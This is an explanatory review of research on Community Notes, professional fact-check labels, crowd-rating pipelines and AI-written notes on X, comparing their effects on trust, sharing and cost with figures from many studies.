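Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 1,810 Americans 36 real posts from X, half of them misleading. One randomly chosen group saw no labels. The other groups saw every misleading post with a bare flag crediting expert fact-checkers, a bare flag crediting community fact-checkers, or a real Community Note that raters on X had found helpful. The table converts the results to a scale of 0 to 100, and its last three columns compare each group with the group that saw no labels.

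| Label on misleading posts | Trust in the label | Misleading posts seemed more misleading by | Accurate posts seemed less misleading by | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert flag | 59 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Community flag | 57 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Community Note | 63 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

The two flags differed only in whom they credited, and people trusted the expert flag slightly more, so participants trusted notes for their explanations, not because they preferred their peers to professionals. In a follow-up with 675 people, the researchers showed the note and the community flag together and estimated that adding an explanation to the flag raised trust by about 5 points.

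Overall, notes were not significantly better than expert flags. Notes made people more suspicious of misleading posts, but flags did more to make them trust unlabeled posts. This implied truth effect did no harm in the experiment, because every misleading post had a label. On X, where some misleading posts have no label, it would lead people to trust those posts too, so the experiment may understate the advantage of notes over flags.

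Drolsbach and colleagues did not test explanations by professional fact-checkers, and a platform would need to know how well those work before replacing them. In *Trust the crowd*, Vu and Saling (2026) compared Community Notes with professional fact-checks in a study of 102 X users. They wrote four false and two true posts about homelessness and corrected the false ones with either a mock Community Note or a mock Reuters Fact Check post. On a scale of 0 to 100, confidence in the false claims fell from 55.0 to 47.4 with the notes and from 55.4 to 49.2 with the Reuters posts.

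Vu and Saling conclude that the two kinds of correction work equally well, but with about 50 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also wrote both kinds themselves, so they tested the effect of the source's reputation, not the quality of volunteers' writing.

### Labels from fact-checkers, users and AI

Larger experiments also find small differences between sources. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, showed 1,018 Dutch people AI-generated images that supported false claims. The labels carried a similar brief correction but credited it to an AI system, fact-checkers or other users (community notes). Their effectiveness did not differ significantly across the two topics, climate change and immigration. Community notes worked best on the immigration images, especially among people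 with strong anti-migrant views, but a result on one of two topics is weak grounds for preferring them.

*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) reports a US experiment with 2,049 people in which warnings from the platform, other users, AI and fact-checkers all reduced trust in false information. The AI warnings worked modestly better than the others.

In *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann showed 1,450 Republicans an imitation Facebook feed in September 2025. In the feed, fictional users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false, and participants could like, share or comment on each post. Among those who engaged with anything, 57.5% engaged with a typical unlabeled false post. Labels crediting AI lowered that by 2.3 percentage points and labels crediting other users by 2.1. Labels crediting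 fact-checkers lowered it by 1.0, too little to distinguish from no effect.

The advantage of AI labels over fact-checkers' labels held up in further checks, but the advantage of other users' labels did not (Hegemann, 2025, *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*). Fact-checkers' labels also had a significant effect, of 1.5 points, once the analysis included people who had engaged with nothing. All these effects are small, and counting comments that objected to a false post as engagement may have partly obscured them.

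People's opinion of AI may affect how well its labels work. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) gave participants a false claim that falling gun ownership had reduced violent crime in Kentucky, then a correction from an automated fact-checker. When the researchers described the system as 67% accurate, people whose views on gun control fitted the claim were more likely to keep believing it. Prior views mattered less when the stated accuracy was 97%. The study did not include a human fact-checker, so it can't show whether mistakes would damage trust in a human in the same way.

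A persuasive label can also do harm. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports that an early LLM's fact-checks of political headlines could lower belief in true headlines that the LLM had wrongly called false, and could raise belief in dubious headlines when the LLM was unsure. Today's models make different mistakes, but the finding shows why platforms should not judge a label by its persuasiveness alone.

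### People who distrust fact-checkers

Fact-checkers' labels work even on people who distrust fact-checkers, though less well. Martel and Rand (2024) ran 21 experiments with 14,133 participants for *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*. According to *Fact-checking works* (2024), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, labels reduced belief in false content by 27.6% and willingness to share it by 24.7% on average, and by 12.9% and 16.7% among people with low trust in fact-checkers.

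Distrust therefore makes professional labels less effective, but not useless. It is also unclear whether notes persuade people who distrust fact-checkers. Drolsbach and colleagues found that nearly every group trusted notes more than expert flags. The exception was people who said they relied little on fact-checks, who trusted both about equally.

### What happens after a note appears

The effect of notes on sharing is hard to measure because posts that receive notes differ from those that don't. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts on X from March to June 2023. Users had proposed notes on all of them, but X showed notes on only 6,757.

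For each of those 6,757 posts, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that this average matched the real post's reposts, likes, replies and views until its note appeared. They then attributed the gap between the two over the next 48 hours to the note.

| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction in the post's total |
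|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

Notes reduced the number of people who shared or publicly approved of posts much more than the number who saw them. Some people may still have believed the claims but become less willing to say so.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, covered a longer period, October 2022 to June 2024, and 237,180 English posts. They paired posts that had a shown note with posts that did not, matching them on features such as the author's followers and the topic. They assigned both posts in a pair the same "note time" and compared how reposting changed from the four hours before it to the twelve hours after.

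This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose both posts in a pair were getting 100 reposts an hour before one received a note. Afterwards, the noted post gets 30 an hour and its partner gets 77, because interest in any post fades. Without the note, the noted post would be expected to get 77 as well, so the note cut reposting by 61%.

The researchers' actual estimate was 61.2%. The effect grew from 36% in the first hour to 67% in the twelfth. Their 2024 preprint, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, gave 62.0%, which Miller and colleagues still quote.

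The 46% and 61% estimates differ largely because the studies cover different dates. Slaughter and colleagues studied March to June 2023, and they report that Chuai's team had estimated reductions of 55.2%, 49.6%, 45.6% and 47.5% for those months. The effect then grew as the programme developed. The studies also measured the effect over different periods, 48 hours in one and 12 hours in the other.

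Both teams compared noted posts with posts whose proposed notes had failed. This could overstate the notes' effect, because a note may succeed when the falsehood is obvious, and people might have stopped reposting an obvious falsehood anyway. To check for this, Slaughter and colleagues repeated the analysis using only comparison posts whose notes had scored highly, and their conclusions did not change.

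A randomised test by X avoids this problem. According to Slaughter and colleagues, people who were shown notes on misleading posts liked and reposted those posts 25% to 34% less than people who were not. A test on individuals would be expected to give a lower figure, because it misses the further reposts prevented when one person decides not to share.

Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced reposts by left-leaning and right-leaning users by almost the same amount, about 63%. Notes were less effective on political posts and on posts from influential accounts. They also reduced reposts less among people who had interacted with the author before (59%) than among people who had not (68%).

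### Deleted posts

Notes also prompt some authors to delete their posts. X's data did not show when a post disappeared, so Chuai and colleagues could not compare deletions before and after a note. Instead, they compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below X's threshold, as Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues did with first-time writers.

The odds of deletion were 94.3% higher just above the threshold. The preprint had reported 103.4%, which is the source of the common claim that notes double the odds. An increase of 94.3% in the odds would raise a 10% probability of deletion to about 18%, for example. Account suspensions did not jump at the threshold, which suggests that authors were responding to the notes rather than to punishment by X.

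### Why the total effect is much smaller

Laprevotte says that notes have historically appeared after roughly 80% of a post's engagement, which limits how much sharing they can prevent. If a post would have received 1,000 reposts without a note and 800 of them come before the note appears, cutting the remaining 200 by 46% prevents 92 reposts, or about 9% of the total. If the note had appeared after only 300 reposts, the same reduction would have prevented 322, or about 32%.

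The real totals are similar. Slaughter and colleagues' reduction of 11.6% implies that about a quarter of reposting was still to come when the typical note appeared. Chuai and colleagues put the total reduction at 14.9%. The speed of the note accounts for much of the variation:

| Time from post to note | Reduction in total reposts |
|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 4.3% |
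| More than 47 hours | 0.1% |

These figures come from Slaughter and colleagues, who caution that posts with early notes may differ in other ways. Chuai and colleagues estimated by simulation that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after its post, but few notes collect enough ratings that quickly.

Delay also helps to explain why an earlier study seemed to show that notes had no effect. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, examined 30,267 English tweets from before and after Twitter made notes visible to all American users in October 2022. After that change, tweets with helpful notes received 35.5% fewer retweets than expected, compared with tweets whose critical notes had not been rated helpful. But retweets fell by a similar amount, 39.5%, for tweets that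 contributors had defended as accurate and on which no note appeared, so something other than the notes was probably responsible.

The researchers then compared the noted tweets directly with the defended ones and found no significant effect. They estimated that notes reduced retweets by about 17%, but the margin of error ran from a reduction of roughly 41% to an increase of 17%. The true effect could therefore have been the 12% to 15% reduction that later studies found, which this study could not have detected. It counted each tweet's total retweets, most of which came before any note, while the later studies could separate retweets made before a note from those made after.

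The effect on all misinformation is even smaller, because most misleading posts get no note. Suppose notes appear on a fifth of misleading posts, about the same share as for AFP-checked posts on X, and reduce each noted post's total reposts by 15%. If noted and unnoted posts would otherwise get equal numbers of reposts, notes prevent 3% of all reposts of misleading posts. This estimate leaves out any reposts prevented when authors delete posts, or don't publish them because they expect a note.

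### Unwanted effects

A late note can draw attention to a post that people had stopped reading. Among posts whose notes took more than 47 hours to appear, Slaughter and colleagues found that later views rose 13.6% and later replies rose 27.0%, although likes and reposts still fell. Notes also lead people to write angrier and more disgusted replies, according to research reviewed in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025). Borenstein and colleagues cite a study in which accounts gained followers and likes after receiving a note. Notes still reduce sharing on average, but these effects make notes on old, obscure posts a poor use of raters' time.

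### Comparison with professional labels on Meta

Nobody has measured professional labels and crowd-written notes on the same posts, so the best available comparison uses Meta's figures. Chuai and colleagues cite internal data suggesting that labels on false election posts reduced total sharing by about 8%, and Meta's claim that fact-checkers' labels, combined with reduced reach, cut later sharing by about 80%. The 8% can be compared with the total effect of notes on X, and the 80% with the 61% reduction after a note appears. Meta's notes in the United States do not reduce a post's reach, so to prevent as much sharing as the old labels, they would need to appear earlier or on more of the posts that matter.

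## How are crowd ratings combined with machine learning?

Usually, software picks out suspicious posts, lay people narrow them down, and professionals judge the few that remain. This saves experts a lot of time, but if the software misses a misleading post, nobody later in the process sees it. Other systems start with people's judgements and use software to extend them to more posts.

### Facebook's Community Review

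Facebook began Community Review as an American pilot in December 2019, to help fact-checkers choose which posts to examine. Silverman (2019), in *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify False Claims Faster*, sets out the steps:

1. A machine-learning model picks posts that may be false, using signals such as comments that express disbelief and whether the page has spread misinformation before.
2. Several community reviewers identify the post's main claim and search for sources that support or contradict it.
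3. Fact-checkers see the reviewers' combined assessment when they choose what to check.
4. A fact-checker investigates the post and rates it.

Facebook hired the reviewers as part-time contractors through Appen, an Australian data company. It chose people without special expertise because it wanted the sources that an ordinary user would find, according to Axios' *Facebook adding part-time fact-checking contractors* (2019). The polling company YouGov concluded that the reviewers were representative of American Facebook users and judged claims much as most users would. This doesn't show that their judgments were correct. Poynter (2019) reported that fact-checkers told Facebook they had doubts about the reviewers' impartiality and skills but were willing to see the results.

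Silverman's example was a false report of a celebrity's death. If no other outlet mentions the death, or the celebrity is due on stage that evening, reviewers can flag the claim as uncorroborated. The test works well for celebrities because other outlets would report a real death within minutes, but it works badly for a voter's account of one polling station, which other outlets may ignore even if it is true.

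A Facebook spokeswoman told Lead Stories for its *Fact Check* (2020) that the reviewers' findings gave fact-checkers a "directional signal", but that only a fact-checker's false rating would reduce a post's reach. Lead Stories, one of Facebook's paid fact-checking partners, was responding to a viral claim that Appen's contractors were Facebook's fact-checkers and had orders to censor conservatives.

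Reviewers don't need to be as good as journalists at this kind of screening, because a professional examines whatever they pass on, so Resnick and colleagues think that small crowds reading only headlines may be enough. If the platform acted on the crowd's judgement while waiting for a fact-checker, they would want raters to search for evidence. They prefer to use lay juries for appeals and for checking a platform's performance, where speed matters less. Resnick was a paid consultant to Facebook until May 2020.

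Meta (2022) reported that it had extended Community Review to countries including the Philippines and Brazil by the second quarter of that year. There seems to be no later public account of the programme, and no announcement that it ended. It has probably stopped, because Meta's April 2025 description of its fact-checking process included software, users' reports and fact-checkers' own searches but not community reviewers. Meta does not appear to have published how often the reviewers were right or how much time they saved, so there is little evidence about whether the best-known system of this type worked.

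### Reddit's moderators and the "maybe pile"

On Reddit, volunteer moderators run each community and decide what to remove. Bozarth, Im and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 of them about COVID-19 misinformation for *Wisdom of Two Crowds*. Almost all relied heavily on reports from ordinary users to find suspicious posts. For hard cases, moderators asked their own team or expert moderators from other communities.

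Users sometimes abused the report button, and reports are noisy elsewhere too. Bozarth and colleagues cite an internal Twitter study in which only about 10% of the COVID-19 content users flagged as misinformation broke Twitter's rules. Some of the rest may still have been misleading, since the rules covered only certain claims.

The researchers also showed the moderators mock-ups of a queue with additional signals, such as comments disputing a post and other moderators' actions. Nearly half preferred these signals to labels from professional fact-checkers, mainly because the signals helped them judge whether a user meant to deceive. A quarter distrusted professional fact-checkers. This was a small interview study of preferences, so it doesn't show which signals lead to better decisions. It does suggest that moderators need more than a verdict on a claim, because they also weigh the user's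 intent and the likely harm.

### Copying one verdict to many posts

Meta's fact-checking programme uses software both before and after a fact-checker rates a post. The fact-checker tells Meta whether the falsehood is in the caption, the audio, the video, or a combination, and the software then looks for other posts that match on that part. If only the video is false, Meta applies the rating to every post with the same or nearly the same video. If the video misleads only in combination with its caption, both must match.

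Copying labels to matching posts lets a small number of professional fact-checkers cover far more content. Meta reported that in the second half of 2024 it used more than 150,000 fact-checking articles to label more than 27 million pieces of content on Facebook in the European Union, or about 180 per article. On Instagram, it labeled about 23 per article.

The Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* examines a case in which Meta's software missed a copy of a misleading video. In March 2025 the authorities arrested Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, and sent him to the International Criminal Court in the Netherlands. Facebook users then spread footage of a protest in Serbia with added chants of "Duterte!", as if the crowd were supporting him. Fact-checkers rated several versions false, but the software did not recognise another version as a copy.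 That version also had a patriotic song on its soundtrack, and it had about 100,000 views. It was in the queue for fact-checkers, who had too many posts to get to it, and Meta drops posts from the queue after seven days.

The Board thought that the song was a minor variation and that the rating should have carried over. But it also saw a danger in looser matching, since software that ignored differences in the audio might put a "false" label on a video whose new soundtrack explains that the footage is from Serbia. With strict matching, anyone can avoid a label by adding a song, and fact-checkers told the Board that people do make such small changes on purpose.

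Matching claims instead of files would catch more of these copies. In 2020, Full Fact urged Facebook to invest in this. Meta's software only finds posts that may make the same claim and shows them to fact-checkers, who decide whether the rating applies. The Board asked for a separate queue of such posts, and in 2026 Meta replied that its partners already had a tool that finds them.

Some evidence suggests that wrongful labels are uncommon. EFCSN (2025), the European network of fact-checkers, cites Meta's figures that Facebook reinstated fewer than 4% of posts whose owners appealed a fact-check, compared with more than 60% for appeals over other moderated content. However, the network has an interest in the programme, and many people who get a wrong label never appeal. The figure also doesn't measure how many copies went unlabelled.

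If the original verdict is wrong, every label copied from it is wrong too. If 1% of those 150,000 articles were wrong and each led to the average 180 labels, Meta would have put about 270,000 wrong labels on Facebook posts in six months.

### Feeding crowd ratings into a model

Crowd ratings can also be used in the software that ranks people's feeds, as Allen and colleagues recommend. The lower an article's average accuracy rating, the fewer people would see it.

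Gradual ranking avoids the errors that come with a cutoff. If a platform labels every article that scores below 4 on a seven-point accuracy scale, an article at 3.9 gets a warning and one at 4.1 gets nothing, although the crowd rated them almost the same. With gradual ranking, both lose about the same amount of reach. Lower ranking also prevents some people from seeing a falsehood, which matters because repetition makes a claim seem truer. The drawback is that readers and authors see no explanation. The Oversight Board has criticised Meta for demoting posts without telling users or giving them a way to appeal.

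Crowd ratings can also be used to train a classifier, a model that learns from labeled examples to judge new posts. Classifiers for false news tend to fail when the news moves to subjects they weren't trained on, for example at the start of a pandemic. Allen and colleagues suggest that fresh ratings from lay people could keep a classifier up to date faster than professional verdicts, which are few and slow to arrive. Godel and colleagues trained models on the crowd's answers, with the modest gains described earlier.

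### Training on one fact-checker's verdicts

Developers often train misinformation classifiers on verdicts from a single fact-checker and treat those verdicts as the truth. Allen and colleagues warn against this because their three fact-checkers often disagreed. A randomly chosen pair gave the same verdict on about 63% of the articles, which is the half on which all three agreed plus a third of those on which only two did. A classifier that perfectly reproduced one fact-checker's verdicts would therefore match another's on only about 63% of articles.

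A fact-checker's occasional mistakes do limited damage, because a model trained on thousands of examples learns the general pattern, but consistent habits do more. If the fact-checker calls every article with an exaggerated headline misleading, the model will learn to do the same across millions of posts. Testing the model against more verdicts by the same person would not reveal the problem, because those verdicts would reflect the same habit. The choice of fact-checker also matters a great deal, since the correlation between pairs of the three fact-checkers ranged from 0.53 to 0.81.

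A better method is to have several people rate each training article, record their disagreement, and test the model against fact-checkers whose verdicts were not used in training. Averaging ten lay ratings cheaply reduces the effect of individual quirks, but it keeps the mistakes that most raters share.

Training data can also be biased if a model chooses which posts people check, because the data will include only posts the model flagged and none of the misinformation it missed. A platform can correct for this by sending people some randomly chosen posts as well.

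### Sending each post to a model, a crowd or an expert

A funnel sends every post through the same steps, whereas a routing system decides for each post whether software, the crowd or experts should judge it. *Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021) summarises a framework of this kind proposed by Gianluca Demartini, Stefano Mizzaro and Damiano Spina. The framework is based on the different strengths of software, experts and the crowd. Software is cheap and can handle any volume, experts are accurate, and both experts and the crowd make it easier to explain a verdict and control bias.

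Other researchers have designed parts of such a system. Shabani and Sokhn's model analyses a news item to determine whether to ask a lay crowd about it. Kim and colleagues used signals from the crowd to select items for experts. In 2022, La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro proposed a framework that combines software, a crowd and experts, according to *aedFaCT* (2023).

In a simple routing rule, a classifier might first estimate the probability that a post is misleading. If the estimate is above 95% or below 5%, the platform accepts the classifier's verdict. Otherwise ten lay people rate the post, and if at least eight agree, the platform accepts their verdict. The remaining posts go to an expert. Stricter thresholds cost more but should reduce errors.

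The rule works only if the classifier's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. For example, about 95 in 100 posts that it rates 95% likely to be misleading should be misleading. This may be true for familiar subjects but not for new ones, where the classifier can be confident and wrong.

Agreement within a crowd can also mislead. In the experiment by Resnick and colleagues, raters who had all seen the same links agreed more, probably because they made some of the same mistakes. A system that treats agreement as confidence would accept those mistakes without asking an expert. The posts that do reach experts will often divide them too, so one expert's verdict may not settle the question.

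Meta already takes stronger action when it is more confident. If software predicts that a post is misinformation, Meta may temporarily show it lower in the feed, but it waits for a fact-checker before adding a "false" label. In the Duterte case, the temporary demotion was the only action Meta took.

### What it costs to rate 10,000 posts a day

Allen and colleagues paid raters about $0.90 in total for ten ratings of one headline. Resnick and colleagues paid $1 for each rating by someone who had searched for evidence. At that price, the four ratings needed to match one journalist cost $4, and matching two journalists would cost about $7 and three about $15.

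Suppose a platform's software selects 10,000 posts a day. Ten people rate each headline, the 2,000 most suspicious posts go to raters who search for evidence, and 200 go to experts, who spend 30 minutes on each, the time limit in the headline study.

| Step | Posts a day | Cost per post | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten headline ratings | 10,000 | $0.90 | $9,000 |
| Four ratings with searching | 2,000 | $4 | $8,000 |
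| Expert check | 200 | 30 minutes | 100 hours |

Crowd ratings would cost $17,000 a day, or about $6.2 million a year, and the platform would need 12 or 13 fact-checkers working eight-hour days. Rating all 10,000 daily posts at $4 each would cost $14.6 million a year. Having experts check every post would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people.

These figures leave out recruitment, supervision and software, and they use 2020 pay rates. Thirty minutes is also optimistic for a check that a fact-checker has to write up and publish. Even so, a large company could afford the crowd. Expert time is scarcer, since 200 checks a day is close to the roughly 250 a day that the Duke Reporters' Lab counted worldwide in early 2025.

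Crowd ratings are affordable only if software first reduces the number of items to rate. Resnick and colleagues doubt that a platform could pay for ratings of even a tiny fraction of its posts, but they think it could afford to rate each news article once instead of rating every post that links to it. Matching also lets one verdict cover many posts. At Facebook's European average of 180 labels per fact-checking article, 200 expert verdicts a day could put labels on 36,000 posts.

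Collecting ratings also takes time. Resnick and colleagues needed a median of 17 to 19 hours to get all 54 ratings of an article. Four or ten ratings would come in sooner, but each additional step adds delay during the hours when a post spreads fastest.

### Posts that the software never selects

Suppose 2,000 misleading posts are circulating and the software selects 10,000 posts, including 1,200 (60%) of the misleading ones. The headline raters forward 80% of those 1,200, or 960. The raters who search and the experts together recognise 80% of the 960, or 768. The system has caught 38% of the misleading posts, although each step caught at least 60% of those that reached it. Even if the raters and experts made no mistakes, the system would catch only 60%, because the software missed the rest.

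The share of misinformation that software catches is unknown, but one signal it uses is often missing. Facebook's model looked for comments expressing disbelief. Research that Bozarth and colleagues review found that only about 15% of Reddit posts with false claims had even one comment correcting them, so a model that relied on corrections alone would miss the rest. Such comments were also more common and better received in the general forum r/politics than in forums for supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. The signal is therefore likely to be weakest where readers share the belief.

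Using several signals helps, since a page's record doesn't depend on its readers' doubts. A platform can also estimate how many misleading posts its software misses by having headline raters judge a random sample of the posts it did not select. Judging 500 of these posts a day would cost $450 a day. If one in 1,000 unselected posts were misleading, the sample would contain about 15 a month, enough to roughly estimate the total and provide examples for retraining the software.

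### Merging several notes into one

Supernotes, a research system by De and colleagues, uses an LLM to combine notes that contributors have already proposed on a post into a new one. A second model then predicts how helpful raters would find the new note. The motivation, as Laprevotte reports it, is that X never shows a note on 91% of the posts that have at least one proposed.

Merging could help because competing notes divide the available raters. Suppose a post has three similar notes with 20 ratings each. Under X's main formula, with the typical raters from the earlier examples, each note needs about 78% of its ratings to be "helpful". If the same people had rated a single merged note, it would have 60 ratings and need only about 66%. But the old ratings cannot carry over to a merged note, because nobody has rated the new text.

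A merged note can also include the best source from each draft and leave out a phrase that annoyed one side. It cannot add evidence that no contributor found, and if they all made the same mistake, the merged note will probably repeat it. Where the drafts contradict each other, as they did in the Los Angeles election, the LLM has to choose between them. The second model offers little protection against a wrong choice, because it predicts whether raters will like a note, not whether the note is true. People still do the original research for Supernotes, whereas X's AI note writers start from the post.

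## What happens when AI writes the notes and people rate them?

AI now writes more than half of the notes that X shows, and most of these AI notes come from six accounts that X runs. Raters still decide which notes appear, under the same scoring rule as before. On the same posts, they like AI notes about as much as human ones or slightly more. There seems to be no published expert check of whether the AI notes are as accurate as human ones.

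### How an outside program earns the right to write

X announced its interface for AI note writers in July 2025 and admitted the first one on 2 September 2025. Anyone can connect a program using an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and does not already belong to a contributor. The program can fetch posts that may need a note, test a draft, submit or delete a note, and read its ratings. Raters see purple text marking the note as AI-written.

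A new program first has to submit notes that don't yet go to raters. According to Miller and colleagues, its 50 most recent notes must pass three tests:

- At least 95% must have links that work.
- A classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse.
- Enough of them must resemble notes that X has shown before. A model called ClaimOpinion, trained on past ratings, scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claims without giving an opinion. At least 30% must score above the weakest fifth of shown notes, and no more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth.

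These tests exclude few operators. Of 65 accounts that started the process, five failed on quality, 28 stopped before sending anything to raters, and 32 submitted notes. Of the accounts that submitted notes, 19 are still active.

None of the tests checks whether the linked page supports the note, so careful operators do this themselves. *World's First AI Community Note* (Young, 2025) describes a bot that copies the text of the cited page and asks an LLM whether the text supports the note, because LLMs often invent links.

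X supplies candidate posts in four feeds, and a writer needs a good record to see the larger ones.

| Feed | Sign that a post needs a note | Posts a day | Median age of posts | What the writer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests for a note, the strongest signal | 428 | 10.1 hours | Admission only |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 100 notes written, a hit rate of at least 5%, and at most 10% rejected |
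| XL | One request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | Same as Large |
| XXL | An indirect sign, such as a user asking X's chatbot Grok if the post is true | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | Same as Large, and 100 more shown notes than rejected ones in 90 days |

The hit rate also sets how many notes a program may submit:

hit rate = (notes shown − notes rejected) / all notes counted

X calculates the hit rate over 14 days and leaves out notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict. According to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, a new writer may submit ten notes a day. A hit rate of 10% raises the limit to 50, and 20% raises it to the maximum of 500. For example, if 100 of a program's notes count, and X shows 25 while raters reject 5, its hit rate is 25% minus 5%, or 20%, and it can submit 500 notes a day. Human writers average a hit rate of about 1.4%, since X shows 10.4% of their counted notes and raters reject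 9.0%. An AI writer with that rate would stay on the Small feed.

### X's own Community Writer

The most productive AI writer is the Community Writer, which X's staff built and released as open-source software. It works in five steps.

1. **Choosing posts.** The program collects posts from all four feeds. A model trained on which posts received a shown note in the past estimates each post's chances from its content, its spread and its author's record. The program skips this filter for the Small feed.
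2. **Drafting.** Two versions of Grok research the post by searching the web and X and examining images and video. One is the general model, Grok 4.20, working from a detailed prompt. The other, CN Grok, has had extra training on what raters found helpful. Each writes up to three drafts or declines, and ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each.
3. **Rejecting.** One model predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. Another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. A third compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note says that a video is old, for example, the source must show the same video.
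4. **Trying again.** The program looks again at some very recent posts after 45 minutes. If X has not yet shown a note it submitted, it drafts another after one hour and again after three, and submits it only if it differs enough from the first.
5. **Deleting.** Once three ratings have arrived, a model checks every minute whether the note still has a realistic chance. If not, the program deletes it, so that raters don't waste time on it. Deleted notes still count against the writer's hit rate.

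Few posts or drafts lead to a note that X shows. Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the XXL feed supplied 682,889 posts. The first filter kept 116,649 of them, the models drafted notes on 76,787, and the program submitted notes on 8,981. X showed notes on 946. Across all the feeds, the program drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000, of which X showed about 3,600.

The first filter saves a great deal of work but also discards posts that deserve a note. Before filtering, the XXL feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which X showed a human-written note. Afterwards, 55.8% were left.

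In those four weeks, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of all shown notes, and its shown notes had 55% of the views. Its notes received 22% of the ratings, so other writers used nearly four times as many ratings per shown note. Part of this advantage comes from deleting weak notes before they collect many ratings. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time.

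Miller and his co-authors all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, X's owner, so they have a stake in the result. Their counts are still credible because outsiders can check most of them against X's public data. The bigger limitation is that they measured success by ratings, views and speed, and did not test whether the notes were right.

They also describe AI writing as an addition to human work. Among posts with a shown note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people, which fits that description. But the growth in shown notes suggests that AI has also replaced some human notes. X showed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before the interface opened. If X's own accounts wrote 55% of the September notes, as DiResta found, all other writers produced about 84 shown notes for every 100 shown before the opening. Human writers may be leaving for other reasons,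 or they may see an AI note already in place and decide not to write one.

### An open programme that X dominates

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) is an independent study of the first seven months, written for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes European-style regulation of content moderation. In September 2025, AI accounts wrote 93 notes, or 0.2% of the total. By March 2026, their share was 12.7%. Their share of shown notes grew even faster.

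| Period | Writers counted | Share of shown notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 13.9% | Purnell |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% | Indicator |
| June 2026 | X's Community Writer | 52% | Miller and colleagues |
| September 2026 | Six Community Writer accounts | 55% | DiResta |

The rows count different groups of accounts, but the trend is clear. The online tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author* also includes notes that AI drafted and people revised. By its count, the AI share peaked at 58.8% on 5 May.

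For most of this time, outsiders did not know who was behind the biggest accounts. In May, Indicator described the leading AI writers as anonymous and suggested that power was passing to a small group of hobbyists and researchers. X then published its paper and code, which listed the Community Writer's six accounts. DiResta found that these accounts had written more than 90% of all AI notes in September. Twitter had started the programme so that users, not the company, would decide which posts needed correcting, and she argues that X has now taken back much of that power.

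X defends the Community Writer by saying it uses the same public interface as everyone else, faces the same tests and quotas, and depends on the same raters. DiResta accepts that raters remain a real check, but she points to advantages X keeps even under equal rules. X runs its own models and can afford to generate tens of thousands of drafts. Notes also often cite other posts on X, which its engineers can search for free but outsiders must pay to search.

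Scale then helps X's accounts get access to the larger feeds, where posts arrive sooner. Other AI writers take 64% of their notes from the Small feed, where the median post is already ten hours old. X's advantage does not seem to come from better notes. Counting deleted notes, X shows about 9% of those its own accounts write, a rate similar to that of other leading bots and lower than that of some of the most prolific human writers.

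Raters can block bad notes, but only proposed notes can be shown. If one company's software writes most of the notes, the posts it misses are more likely to go uncorrected. Purnell also warns that a few high-volume operators could introduce a consistent slant that the scoring rule would only partly remove.

### Why two studies seem to disagree about AI notes

The best independent test of AI notes is a field experiment by Li and Bakker, who ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write the notes. It produced no note about 36% of the time, usually because people were unlikely to find the post misleading. Its 1,614 notes covered 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

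X showed the AI notes less often than the human ones, while Purnell found the opposite.

| | Li and Bakker | Purnell |
|---|---|---|
| AI notes | 1,614 from one program | 31,464 from 24 accounts |
| Human notes | 1,332 on the same posts | All 392,451 in the period |
| AI notes shown | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Human notes shown | 18.0% | 8.9% |

The main difference is in the human notes. Purnell counted every note people wrote, including those on obscure posts that few raters saw, while the AI writers worked from posts that users had already flagged. Li and Bakker compared notes on those flagged posts only, and there human notes did twice as well. Purnell's data also included human notes that defended the post as accurate (about 17.6%), which X doesn't display. Without them, X would have shown about 11% of human notes, so they explain only a small part of the gap.

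Purnell's figures may also overstate how well the AI writers did, because X's public files of notes appear to leave out deleted notes. A program that quickly deletes its failures would then look more successful than it was.

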